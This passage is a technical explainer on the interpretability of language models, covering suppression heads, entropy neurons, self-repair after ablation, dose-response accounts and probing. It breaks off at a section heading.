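The training loss of a language model is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the token that came next, so confident mistakes produce a very large loss. Suppose there are two options, and the model's guess is right in 80 percent of similar cases. Before an opposing head acts, the model gives its guess a probability of 0.95. The head then lowers the margin between the two options' logits by 1.56, which reduces the probability to 0.80.

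| | Loss at 0.95 | Loss at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess is right (80% of cases) | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Guess is wrong (20% of cases) | 3.00 | 1.61 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.50 |

The head never changes the answer and increases the loss four times out of five, but it reduces the average loss by more than a fifth. In general, if a guess has probability p and is right with frequency q, raising its margin by a small amount δ changes the average loss by (p − q) × δ. An opposing contribution lowers the margin, so it reduces the average loss while the model is overconfident (p > q) and increases it once p falls below q.

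McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 in GPT-2 small spreads probability over more tokens and reduces overconfidence, whereas most of the model's heads do the opposite. They also state that removing the head's direct effect makes the model underconfident on balance, but this conflicts with their measurement, because removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident.

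On web text, the head lowered the average loss, but it hurt on almost as many tokens as it helped. The table shows that a useful hedge can hurt even more often.

### Copying develops before suppression

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tracked how Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints, handled sentences like the one about Mary and John during training. Early in training, the models favour the repeated name, "John". At step 2,000 of 143,000, the 160-million-parameter model scored the right name above the repeated one in only 32 percent of sentences, although its general prediction error was still falling. Nine further training runs all showed the same dip.

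Attention heads that copy the repeated name were part of the cause. Replacing their outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name raised the margin by 0.80 nats. When Dahiya and Blondin changed only the name these heads read at its first mention, the heads' contribution shifted to the new name.

Head 8.9, which does the most to lower the repeated name's score in the finished model, was almost inactive at step 2,000. It gave the second "John" less than 1 percent of its attention then, 85 percent a thousand steps later and 93 percent at the end of training. Dahiya and Blondin put the head's final weights into the model from step 2,000 and left everything else unchanged. The average margin rose from −0.75 to +0.85, which is 35 percent of the way to its final value. In two larger models, the same change moved the margin 68 and 41 percent of the way.

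Head 8.9 in Pythia and head 10.7 in GPT-2 both attend to a name and lower its score. In the finished Pythia model, lowering the score supports the correct answer because the name is the wrong one. At training step 2,000, the head's effect opposes the correct answer and often prevents the model from giving it.

### Readers and brakes

In the labelling task that Gao and Gao studied, where a model learns from examples to label sentences "foo" or "bar", the opposing signals come from many heads. About ninety *reader* heads in the upper layers of Qwen3-4B attend to the labels of examples that match the new sentence's class, and copy those labels. About two dozen *brake* heads write against whichever label appeared most recently. Gao and Gao chose sets of heads on one group of prompts and removed them on another:

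| Heads removed | Change in margin (nats) | Same number of random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 20 readers, Qwen | −0.74 | +0.02 |
| 24 brakes, Qwen | +1.39 | +0.22 |
| 20 readers, Llama 3.2 | −0.56 | 0.00 |
| 24 brakes, Llama 3.2 | +1.90 | +0.12 |

Removing the brakes nearly tripled Qwen's average margin, but it also made the model lean toward whichever label came last, because the readers favour recent examples. The brakes lower the model's confidence, but they also make its answers depend less on the order of the examples, a benefit that the average margin doesn't measure.

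No single head decides the outcome. In Gao and Gao's account of the logits, which matches the model's margin to within 0.05 nats on average, no head directly contributes more than 0.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. In Llama, removing any one of 288 heads changed the margin by at most 0.12 nats, so a search for individually important heads would have missed the brakes.

The reader heads aren't interchangeable. After Gao and Gao removed seventeen of the twenty, multiplying the output of the other three by four recovered only part of the lost margin. The removed heads evidently carried information that the other three lacked.

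### Suppression neurons and entropy neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues projected neurons' write vectors onto the vocabulary in five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights (*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, 2024). From about the middle layers on, more and more neurons raise the scores of a coherent set of tokens, such as years. Near the very end, the balance shifts abruptly toward *suppression neurons*, which lower the scores of a coherent set of tokens. Pythia models showed much the same pattern.

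A neuron that makes year tokens less likely is active far more often when the next token is a year than when it isn't. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it responds when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that several promoting and suppressing neurons together give a better-calibrated estimate than any one alone. The activation pattern fits this explanation but doesn't establish that the combined estimate is better.

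*Entropy neurons* lower a model's confidence without singling out any tokens. Gurnee and colleagues noticed a last-layer neuron with unusually large weights but almost no direct effect on the logits, which was odd because weight decay should shrink large weights that have no effect. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues found the explanation in the unembedding matrix (*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, 2024). In GPT-2 small, about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions have almost no effect on any token's score, and entropy neurons write almost entirely into those.

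Their output still makes the stream longer, so the final normalisation shrinks every margin without changing the order of the answers.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this by setting neurons to their average activation and measuring the change in loss twice, once with σ recomputed (the total effect) and once with σ fixed (the direct effect). For 100 random neurons, the two effects did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Direct logit attribution, which holds σ fixed, would largely miss these neurons.

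One entropy neuron in GPT-2 small becomes active when a passage repeats and the model can predict the next token by copying. Preventing the neuron's activation from rising above its average before the repetition reduced the entropy of the output, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, by up to 70 percent. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right but prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong.

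### A remembered fact against the prompt

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, tested a model with prompts that contradict what it has learned, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They used only facts that the model completed correctly without the false statement. GPT-2 small still scored the false answer above the correct one in 96 percent of 10,000 cases.

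In the early layers, the signal for "Apple" is strongest at the word "iPhone", and the signal for "Google" is strongest at the word "Google". Attention carries both signals to the end of the text, and contributes more to the lead of "Google" than the MLPs do. The most active heads attend to "Google" whether they push the output toward "Google" or "Apple". Those that push toward "Apple", the factual answer, mainly lower "Google" and do little to raise "Apple", as copy suppression would. This works only if "Apple" already leads the remaining tokens. Ortu and colleagues substantially strengthened the factual answer by increasing a few attention weights.

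Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results on GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B. However, they found that attention heads were much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B, so the specialisation seen in GPT-2 may not carry over to newer models.

Gao and Gao measured a related conflict by using meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", and then swapping them. If R is the part of the margin that follows the examples and P the part that follows the words' meanings, the margin is R + P with the normal labels and R − P with the swapped ones. Two measurements therefore give both parts. The results for four sizes of Qwen3, in nats, were:

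| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the examples (R) | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| Follows word meaning (P) | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| Margin with swapped labels | −0.03 | +0.14 | +0.35 | +1.05 |
| Combined effect of brakes on P | 1.73 | 2.06 | 3.61 | 4.03 |

The readers carry the signal from the examples, while the signal from the words' meaning comes largely through MLPs outside the circuit. Larger models follow the swapped labels more because R grows faster than P. Gao and Gao attribute this to the brakes, which reduce P more strongly in larger models. But the readers' combined effect also grows with each increase in model size, from 2.1 to 5.9 nats overall, so comparing four models isn't enough to tell which of the two matters more.

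When the prompt conflicts with what a model learned in training, suppression can favor either one. In GPT-2 it suppresses the word in the prompt, which favors the learned fact, while in Qwen it suppresses a learned meaning, which favors the prompt.

### A statement against its negation

"What is not the capital of Spain?" calls for any answer except Madrid. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) put such questions to eight models that had correctly answered the versions without "not". The models repeated their original answer in 37 to 71 percent of cases, more often when they had been more confident in it. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated it about 40 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 52 percent.

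In Gemma 3 12B, three groups of components change the answer when negation succeeds. Heads that read "Spain" and support "Madrid" attend to "Spain" less. Other heads attend more to "the capital of", and support cities in general. Certain MLP neurons promote a favoured alternative, such as "Paris". Much of the work against "Madrid" therefore consists of withdrawn support, where copy suppression would add a negative contribution. The margin is what counts in either case:

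new margin of Madrid over Paris = old margin − support withdrawn from Madrid − support added to Paris

If the old margin is large enough, "Madrid" still wins. The neurons also push toward much the same alternative whichever answer the question excludes, so if that alternative is "Paris", they push toward the wrong answer when the question is about France.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to weak suppression. In one important head, attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36 to 9 percent when negation succeeded, but only from 38 to 17 percent when it failed. But their interventions suggest that the alternative's weakness matters more. Removing what the selected heads took from those words changed only 5 percent of the failed answers, while doubling the neurons' response to negation changed 41 percent. Other heads may still have supported the original answer, so the removal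 test doesn't rule out weak suppression.

### Useful correction or by-product?

These cases suggest that opposing signals correct errors. Oskin found that opposing contributions were seven times as large as the net total in the median model. He argues that most of them are instead a by-product of keeping the residual stream organised.

The transplant in Pythia is the most direct evidence for correction, because adding a suppressing head to a model that lacked one repaired many of its answers. The brakes' effect on recency and the entropy neurons' effect on confident mistakes also support correction. But McDougall and colleagues stress that a component's present use may not be the reason it formed. They consider three reasons negative heads may have formed: to reduce overconfidence, to undo naive copying, or to cancel a side effect of GPT-2's design.

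GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, so a token's embedding, if left in the residual stream, raises that token's own score as the next word. McDougall and colleagues found that deleting the embedding after the first MLP layer slightly lowered the loss, from 3.047 to 3.044, so it was no longer useful by then. Copy-suppressing heads might therefore just remove this leftover signal. But Pythia uses separate matrices and also has such heads, although weaker ones, so this can't be the whole explanation. In Pythia, suppression grew soon after copying had begun to cause errors, which better fits the idea that it developed to correct them. Dahiya and Blondin leave open whether the copying caused the suppression to develop.

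Gao and Gao tested whether brakes form during training because they correct a preference for recent labels. They fine-tuned a model on long prompts where this preference reduced accuracy, which should have strengthened the brakes if the explanation were right. After 400 steps, the readers had become three times as important, but removing the brakes had about the same effect as before (+1.32 nats against +1.44). Such a short run is weak evidence about how the brakes first formed.

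Some neurons do seem to clear away signals routinely. Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all of the most frequently active neurons have incoming and outgoing weights that point in nearly opposite directions, so they tend to shrink the signal they detect. Most are in the first quarter of the layers. Shrinking signals on most tokens fits Oskin's view better than responding to doubtful guesses would, but Gurnee and colleagues list the pattern as unexplained, and nothing links these neurons to the opposing contributions that Oskin counted.

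The two views also concern largely different components. The case studies cover heads and neurons that stood out because of their effects, while Oskin's total sums tens of thousands of mostly small contributions. Entropy neurons add little to that total because they write in directions that barely affect the unembedding's output. Both views could therefore be right about the components they cover. A more direct test would be to remove the many small opposing contributions, leave the known suppressing heads and neurons in place, and check whether the model becomes overconfident.

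## Why other units seem to compensate

When researchers remove a component from a language model, later components often change in a way that compensates for part of the lost effect. Because of this *self-repair*, ablation understates how much the removed component contributed. Some of the change comes from opposing units, whose output shrinks once the signal they counteract is gone. Researchers disagree about whether that explains all of it, or whether models also contain backup components that become active only when others fail.

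Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair for an attention head as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Ablation alone would therefore understate the head's contribution by more than half.

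### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while studying GPT-2 small. When they removed the name movers, other heads, which they called *backup name movers*, copied the name more strongly. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random units so that a network learns not to rely on any one of them.

McGrath and colleagues ruled out dropout as a necessary cause by finding the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without it. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the top answer's logit with how far that logit fell when the layer was resample-ablated. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the contribution. It should have been at least as large, since later layers also lose an input.

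Two changes compensated for the loss. A later attention layer contributed more than before, which McGrath and colleagues named the *Hydra effect* after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. At the middle layers, together they recovered about 70 percent of the loss. At layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the recovery came from the MLPs, and it was close to proportional to the contribution removed, with a straight line explaining 92 percent of its variation.

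The late MLPs behave like a milder version of the toy example in which a later unit cancels a signal x by adding −x. The Hydra effect is more like a later unit that adds nothing while x is present and supplies x's usual value when x is missing. Deleting the earlier unit leaves the output unchanged in both cases, so an experimenter can't tell from deletion alone whether the later unit cancels x or replaces it when it is missing.

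McGrath and colleagues were puzzled that a model can compensate for missing layers, since nobody removes its layers in normal use. They conjecture that training sometimes breaks components, which would favor robust models.

### Rescaling and erasure

Rushing and Nanda asked whether self-repair also occurs for single heads and ordinary text. They replaced the outputs of individual heads in several models with outputs from unrelated text, using a million tokens for most of the smaller models. They focused on the 2 percent of tokens where each head contributed most. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so replacing the head's output improved the prediction.

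Part of the repair needs no other component to change, because removing a head usually shrinks σ, the divisor in the final normalisation. If σ′ is the value after removal, the logit changes by

(σ/σ′ − 1) × old logit + (σ/σ′) × change in the head's contribution

If the old logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and σ/σ′ is only 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Rescaling alone offsets more than half of the lost 0.5.

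Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30 percent of a head's direct contribution, averaged over many layers. Elsewhere they describe the figure as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity, and they advise treating it as a rough indication. Before averaging, they capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 because the raw ratios were too erratic.

The late MLP layers supply another part of the self-repair through what Rushing and Nanda call *anti-erasure*. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit and a later neuron that reads it adds −0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. Removing the early component also stops the neuron from subtracting 0.7x, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, and the measured self-repair is 0.7x. When they removed a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, the neuron that repaired most had typically been lowering the correct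 token's logit and now lowered it less.

A few neurons often do much of the compensating. In Llama-7B, a single one of the last layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least a tenth of one head's lost contribution in more than 40 percent of cases. But the neurons differ between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation".

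They also offer a more speculative account, the *iterative inference hypothesis*, in which the stream holds a draft of the final answer and each layer corrects what is still wrong with it. If one head fails to copy a name, the stream still contains the signal that a name is needed, and a later head that can copy names does so. Their finding that the backup name movers also copy names on ordinary text, with nothing removed, supports this hypothesis. However, heads that perform basic jobs, such as looking up the previous token, did not seem to be repaired, which is evidence against it.

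Layers also oppose each other when nothing has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, the two contributions point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. This pattern appears gradually during training. When the researchers changed the size of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion, so a model like this would appear to repair itself whenever someone removed a layer. GPT-2 doesn't show the pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup name movers.

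### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. They say later units respond to an earlier signal at a fixed rate, whether or not anyone has interfered with that signal, and an ablation only makes this rate visible.

Four language models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) judged statements as true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. The experiment kept only the pairs that a model judged correctly, 478 to 598 per model, and measured the margin between the "true" and "false" answers.

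In each model, one or two neurons, called the *core*, accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the margin. This share was measured by replacing the core's activation with its activation from the twin statement. That swap removes evidence for the right verdict and adds evidence for the wrong one. If the margin changes linearly with the core's activation, only removing the core's signal would reduce the margin by about half as much, 26 to 28 percent.

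The *dose* expresses how much of the core's signal remains:

dose = 2 × (value put in − midpoint) / (own activation − twin's activation)

where the midpoint is the average of the two activations. A dose of 1 is the intact model, 0 means that the core no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 is the full swap. For example, suppose a core neuron has an activation of 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one.

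| Activation put in | Dose, true statement | Dose, false twin |
|---|---|---|
| Its own (5 or 1) | 1 | 1 |
| The midpoint (3) | 0 | 0 |
| The twin's (1 or 5) | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −1.5 | +1.5 |

Zero ablation sends later units a stronger "false" signal than any false statement does, rather than removing this neuron's signal. This makes the verdict worse on the true statement and better on the false one. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can be large for pairs whose activations are close together. Ahmad and colleagues measured doses of up to 5.1 in magnitude. With resample ablation, the dose depends on which replacement the experimenter draws.

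### Counterweights and relays

Ahmad and colleagues then measured what later units do at each dose. Most of these units are single MLP neurons, but a few are channels or mixtures of channels inside attention heads, so they call them all *directions*. They chose the directions from the weights alone, by looking for write vectors that strongly raise or lower the scores of words such as "true", "wrong" or "lie".

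To measure a direction's contribution E, they held the core at the chosen dose, gave the direction the value it would have on the twin statement at that same dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive E means that the direction supports the correct verdict. For doses between −1 and 1, the results lay close to a straight line:

E = own + γ × dose

The slope γ is how much the verdict changes through this direction per unit change in the core's signal, and "own" is what the direction contributes when the core carries no signal. A direction with a negative slope is a *counterweight*, and one with a positive slope is a *relay*.

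For example, a hypothetical counterweight might have own = 0.2 and γ = −0.6. In the intact model, where the core's signal is 1, it contributes 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, which opposes the verdict. With the core's signal removed, it contributes +0.2, which supports the verdict. Someone who compared only these two states would think the unit had changed to compensate for the loss. But own and γ are the same in both states. The contribution rises because the unit subtracts 0.6 for every unit of signal, and the signal is now zero.

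Real counterweights were often weaker. The table shows the contributions, in nats, that the fitted lines imply for one well-fitting neuron from each model, averaged over true and false statements.

| Model | Intact (dose 1) | Signal removed (dose 0) | Full swap (dose −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.05 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Gemma | −0.94 | −0.22 | +0.51 |
| Qwen | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Mistral | −0.79 | −0.39 | +0.01 |

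All four neurons still push against the verdict when the signal is removed, but less than before. Qwen's neuron pushes against it even after a full swap, and pushes toward it only when the core receives an even stronger signal for the wrong verdict.

Of the 81 directions that the core could reach, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Seven of the other 13 had slopes near zero, and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The proportion of counterweights is weak evidence about models in general, because the directions were selected for the words they affect.

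"Following the law" here means having a reliable slope. The test didn't require the response to be a straight line, so Ahmad and colleagues tested the shape separately. They fitted lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then ran the models at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65 to 91 percent of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model. Joining the neighbouring measured points predicted the new ones better, so the true responses curve slightly. They flatten out beyond a full swap.

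The straight line could also explain the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. If replacements come equally from true and false statements, the dose is sometimes near 1 and sometimes near −1, so the invented counterweight contributes about −0.4 in the first case and +0.8 in the second. Its contribution varies because the experimenter has not controlled the dose, even though its slope is constant.

It is less clear how much of the compensation comes from the counterweights. After a full swap in Gemma, the neuron in the table restored 17 percent of the lost margin on true statements and 25 percent on false ones. Llama's neuron had almost no effect. The study shows that many units respond at a steady rate, but it doesn't add up their responses to see whether they account for all of the compensation.

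Rushing and Nanda found that rescaling had a substantial effect in deletion experiments, but in Ahmad and colleagues' swap experiments it explained at most 4.5 percent of the change in the three neurons they checked. The results are compatible because a deletion usually shrinks the residual stream, whereas a swap puts in a signal of similar or larger size. Ahmad and colleagues say their check doesn't carry over to deletions.

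### Predicting the response from the weights

If γ is a fixed property of the network, we should be able to learn something about it from the weights. For a later neuron, the slope is roughly the product of three factors: the dot product of the core's write vector and the neuron's incoming weights, the slope of the neuron's nonlinearity, and the effect of the neuron's write vector on the verdict.

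Ahmad and colleagues calculated the first factor as the absolute cosine between the write vector and the incoming weights, compared with 2,000 random units from the same layer. Across directions, the rank correlation between this alignment and the size of γ was 0.55 in Llama, 0.73 in Mistral and 0.82 in both Gemma and Qwen. Researchers can therefore estimate from the weights, before any experiment, which units will appear to compensate most.

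The alignment has no sign, so it can't show whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay. It also doesn't give the value of γ, and it misses any influence that the core has by changing where a later head attends. Alignment matters only if the core's signal can reach the unit. Some of the best-aligned neurons in the study were in the same layer as the core or an earlier one, so they could not respond to it.

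Another limitation is that the alignment tracked the size of a direction's contribution in the intact model about as well as it tracked γ. Because the intact contribution is own + γ, the two are hard to tell apart, and the correlation with γ may partly reflect that important units read important signals.

### Backups that are dormant until needed

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes self-repair in the opposite way, as the activation of dormant backups. In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers lowered the right name's margin over the repeated one only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup name movers rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times the total damage of removing each separately.

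Gong and colleagues looked for backups by removing each candidate head twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the name movers. They ranked heads by how much the effect grew, and scored the ranking by the probability that a known backup ranks above another head, where 0.5 is chance. Their method reached 0.94, and the best method that used only the intact model reached 0.67. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the ranking no longer identified the backups, so the backups' response depends on which heads are missing.

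They also tested whether the backups' response affects the answer. After removing the name movers, they held the eight heads at their original outputs, which eliminated a further 0.57 of the margin. When they kept the normalisation fixed, the ranking improved to 0.98, so rescaling wasn't responsible for it.

A short proof explains why methods that examine only the intact model can fail. Let q be 1 when the main route works and 0 when it doesn't, let b be the activation of a backup, and let the output be

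q + (1 − q) × b

When q = 1, the output is 1 whatever b is, so deleting the backup has no effect and its gradient is zero, as for a useless unit. When q = 0, the output is b. The proof shows that a backup can be perfectly dormant. As a group, the heads in GPT-2 are not dormant in this way, since they already contributed 0.57 in the intact model.

The evidence beyond this case is weaker. In eleven of twelve tests on four kinds of head, the correlation between the ranking and measured repair had the expected sign, but the average correlation across all twelve was only 0.12.

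### Removing retrieval heads one by one

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much each kind of response contributes. They used the same name task and removed more and more *retrieval heads*, which find the right name in the text and raise its score. The loss that reaches the output splits up exactly:

harm = contribution removed − suppression released − backup response − rescaling

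Released suppression is the amount by which copy-suppression heads lower the name's logit less than before. The backup response is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten retrieval heads caused 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from released suppression and 0.51 from the backup response. Removing twenty heads produced a backup response at least twice as large as the released suppression.

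The balance differs between models. The table gives results for Pythia models when the retrieval heads lose roughly 0.8 to 0.9 logits. Rounding may put these results off by up to 0.01.

| Parameters | Removed | Suppression released | Backup response | Rescaling | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
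| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The smallest model recovers mainly because its suppression heads suppress less. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the suppression heads contribute nothing to the repair, and other components more than make up the loss. The largest model repairs only about a third of the damage.

One reason is that larger models have less suppression to release. Suppression amounts to about 25 percent of the intact margin in the 410M model and 5 percent in the 12B model. In the four smaller models, the margin rises above its final value partway through the layers and then falls, whereas in the two largest it peaks at the end. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models need late suppression to correct this overshoot.

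Some components can help even when the net response is weak. Holding the most helpful heads of the 12B model at their original outputs increased the harm by 0.30 logits, although the net response of all the surviving heads outside the suppression group was only 0.07. Other heads may be changing in the opposite direction.

The experiment most directly relevant to the dose account removed the retrieval heads' signal only from the inputs of chosen later heads, leaving it in the residual stream for all other components. The suppression heads still suppressed less, but the backup heads' contributions barely changed or fell slightly. Suppression heads therefore respond to the retrieval signal itself, while backup heads seem to respond to the wider changes that its loss causes. An alignment score between the retrieval heads' write vectors and the backup heads' incoming weights would probably miss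 this indirect response.

### Repair after compression

Self-repair matters in practice because developers often compress models to make them cheaper to run. *Quantisation* stores the weights with fewer bits, and *pruning* deletes some of them. Both can damage a component with little visible effect if the rest of the model compensates.

Gupta and colleagues stored the attention weights of the retrieval heads in 4 bits instead of removing the heads. In one test on the 410M model, with deliberately poor quantisation, the contribution of ten heads fell by 1.70 logits, but the margin fell by only 0.54. With better quantisation, the heads lost less, and 55 percent of the loss reached the output in the 410M model and 91 percent in the 12B model. In OPT, another model family, the share rose from 41 percent in the smallest model tested to 98 percent in the largest.

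Pruning half of the attention heads gave a less regular result. Repair shrank with model size when the deleted heads included many of the top retrieval heads, but showed no clear trend when the heads were chosen at random. The experiments left the suppression heads in place, which real compression would not do, and covered only one task. They are still a good reason not to assume that a compression method's results on a small model will hold for a large one.

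### Where the accounts conflict

A unit can be dormant in the intact model and still follow a fixed slope. Much of the disagreement comes from treating the two as opposites. In Gong and colleagues' proof, the backup contributes (1 − q) × b. If q can take values between 0 and 1, this is a straight line in q, and the backup is a counterweight whose own contribution, b, exactly cancels its slope term, −qb, in the intact model. It is therefore silent at first but responds to the smallest loss of signal. A unit that conflicts with the dose account would have to stay flat until the signal fell below some threshold. The table compares three invented units.

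| Unit | Dose 1 | Dose 0.5 | Dose 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes from the start: 0.2 − 0.6 × dose | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Silent but graded: 0.6 − 0.6 × dose | 0 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| Switch that turns on below dose 0.25 | 0 | 0 | +0.6 |

Each unit's contribution rises by 0.6 when the signal disappears, so comparing only the intact and ablated models can't distinguish the units. The middle column shows the difference. A later ReLU unit would behave like the switch if an earlier signal normally kept its input well below zero, so the architecture allows switches. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out switches.

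The dose account fits the suppression heads well. Ahmad and colleagues applied their method to GPT-2 small, with two name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, −0.89. The other negative name mover, 11.10, had a curved response at first, but it became almost straight once they controlled head 10.7 along with the core.

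Five of the seven were backup name movers, and their contributions at half doses also lay close to the lines, which is evidence against a switch in those heads. The backups also responded more when Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers, which points the same way. Both descriptions can be true of these heads, because they take over part of a lost function but do so gradually, from a level that was already above zero.

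The slopes of the five backup heads add up to only about 0.3, while Gong and colleagues saw the direct contribution of all eight rise by 1.1. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies interfered with different sets of name movers and defined a head's contribution differently. But part of the response may appear only when the whole group is missing. Weakening all three name movers together in small steps, and recording each backup head at every step, would show whether the rest of the rise is gradual too.

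## Signals that can be read inside a network but are not used

A layer may contain a strong, easily readable signal that the output doesn't depend on. Researchers usually look for signals with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as whether a statement is true, from one layer's activations. An accurate probe shows that the layer contains information about the property, but not that later layers use that information, because the probe's weights are different from the network's.

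### Two activations and two sets of weights

Suppose a layer has two units whose outgoing weights are both 1, so that the output is the sum of their activations. On four statements, the activations are:

| Statement | a₁ | a₂ | Output: a₁ + a₂ | Probe: a₁ − a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 1 | 4 | +2 |
| False | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| True | 4 | 2 | 6 | +2 |
| False | 2 | 4 | 6 | −2 |

A probe with weights of 1 and −1 on the two activations recovers their difference and classifies all four statements correctly. The network's output does not depend on this difference, so setting both activations to their average would leave every output unchanged, while the probe's accuracy would fall to chance.

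For a linear readout with weights v, moving the activations a distance δ along the probe's direction w changes the output by δ × (v · w). Here v · w is zero, so the move doesn't change the output, however accurate the probe is.

In a deep network, a signal that has no direct effect on the output may still affect it through other units. For example, a later ReLU unit that computes max(0, a₁ − a₂) would respond to the difference between a₁ and a₂. Showing that a signal has no effect therefore requires measuring the total effect of changing it.

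A unit that is barely active can also contribute a lot to the output. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) trained a network of 36 interconnected units to continue a chaotic time series. They used Shapley values to estimate each unit's contribution at every time step. One unit's activation stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet its contribution was large. The outgoing weights explained part of the mismatch. The unit with the largest weight had a narrow range of activity and a wide range of contributions, and the unit with the smallest weight showed the reverse.

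A signal's share of a layer's activity doesn't show whether the network uses it. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that a probe could identify speech sounds from the top layers of a model tuned to recognise speakers, although those sounds accounted for a negligible fraction of the layers' variation. Later weights could still amplify such a small signal.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model uses a property by erasing what a probe can read. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides:

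1. Train a linear probe to predict a property, such as each word's part of speech, from the final activations.
2. Remove the directions that the probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Let the model predict words from the altered activations, and compare its accuracy with the result of removing equally many random directions.

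The intact model predicted about 94 percent of words correctly.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 133 | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76% | 7% | 12% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
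| End of a phrase | 22 | 83% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could read phrase boundaries well in BERT, but erasing them did not hurt the model's performance. Erasing part of speech clearly did. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because erasing them removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions did nearly as much damage.

In these tests, the model could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, erasing information about phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points from 57.7 percent, so the model may use this information slightly. They also found no correlation between how accurately a probe could read a property and how much damage erasing it caused, though six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

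A probe may find phrase boundaries that earlier layers have already used, because the residual stream can carry a signal long after the layers that needed it. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that in Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, a probe with access to a whole layer succeeded at every depth, but interventions had their largest effect at layer 5.

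### When the erased part is too small

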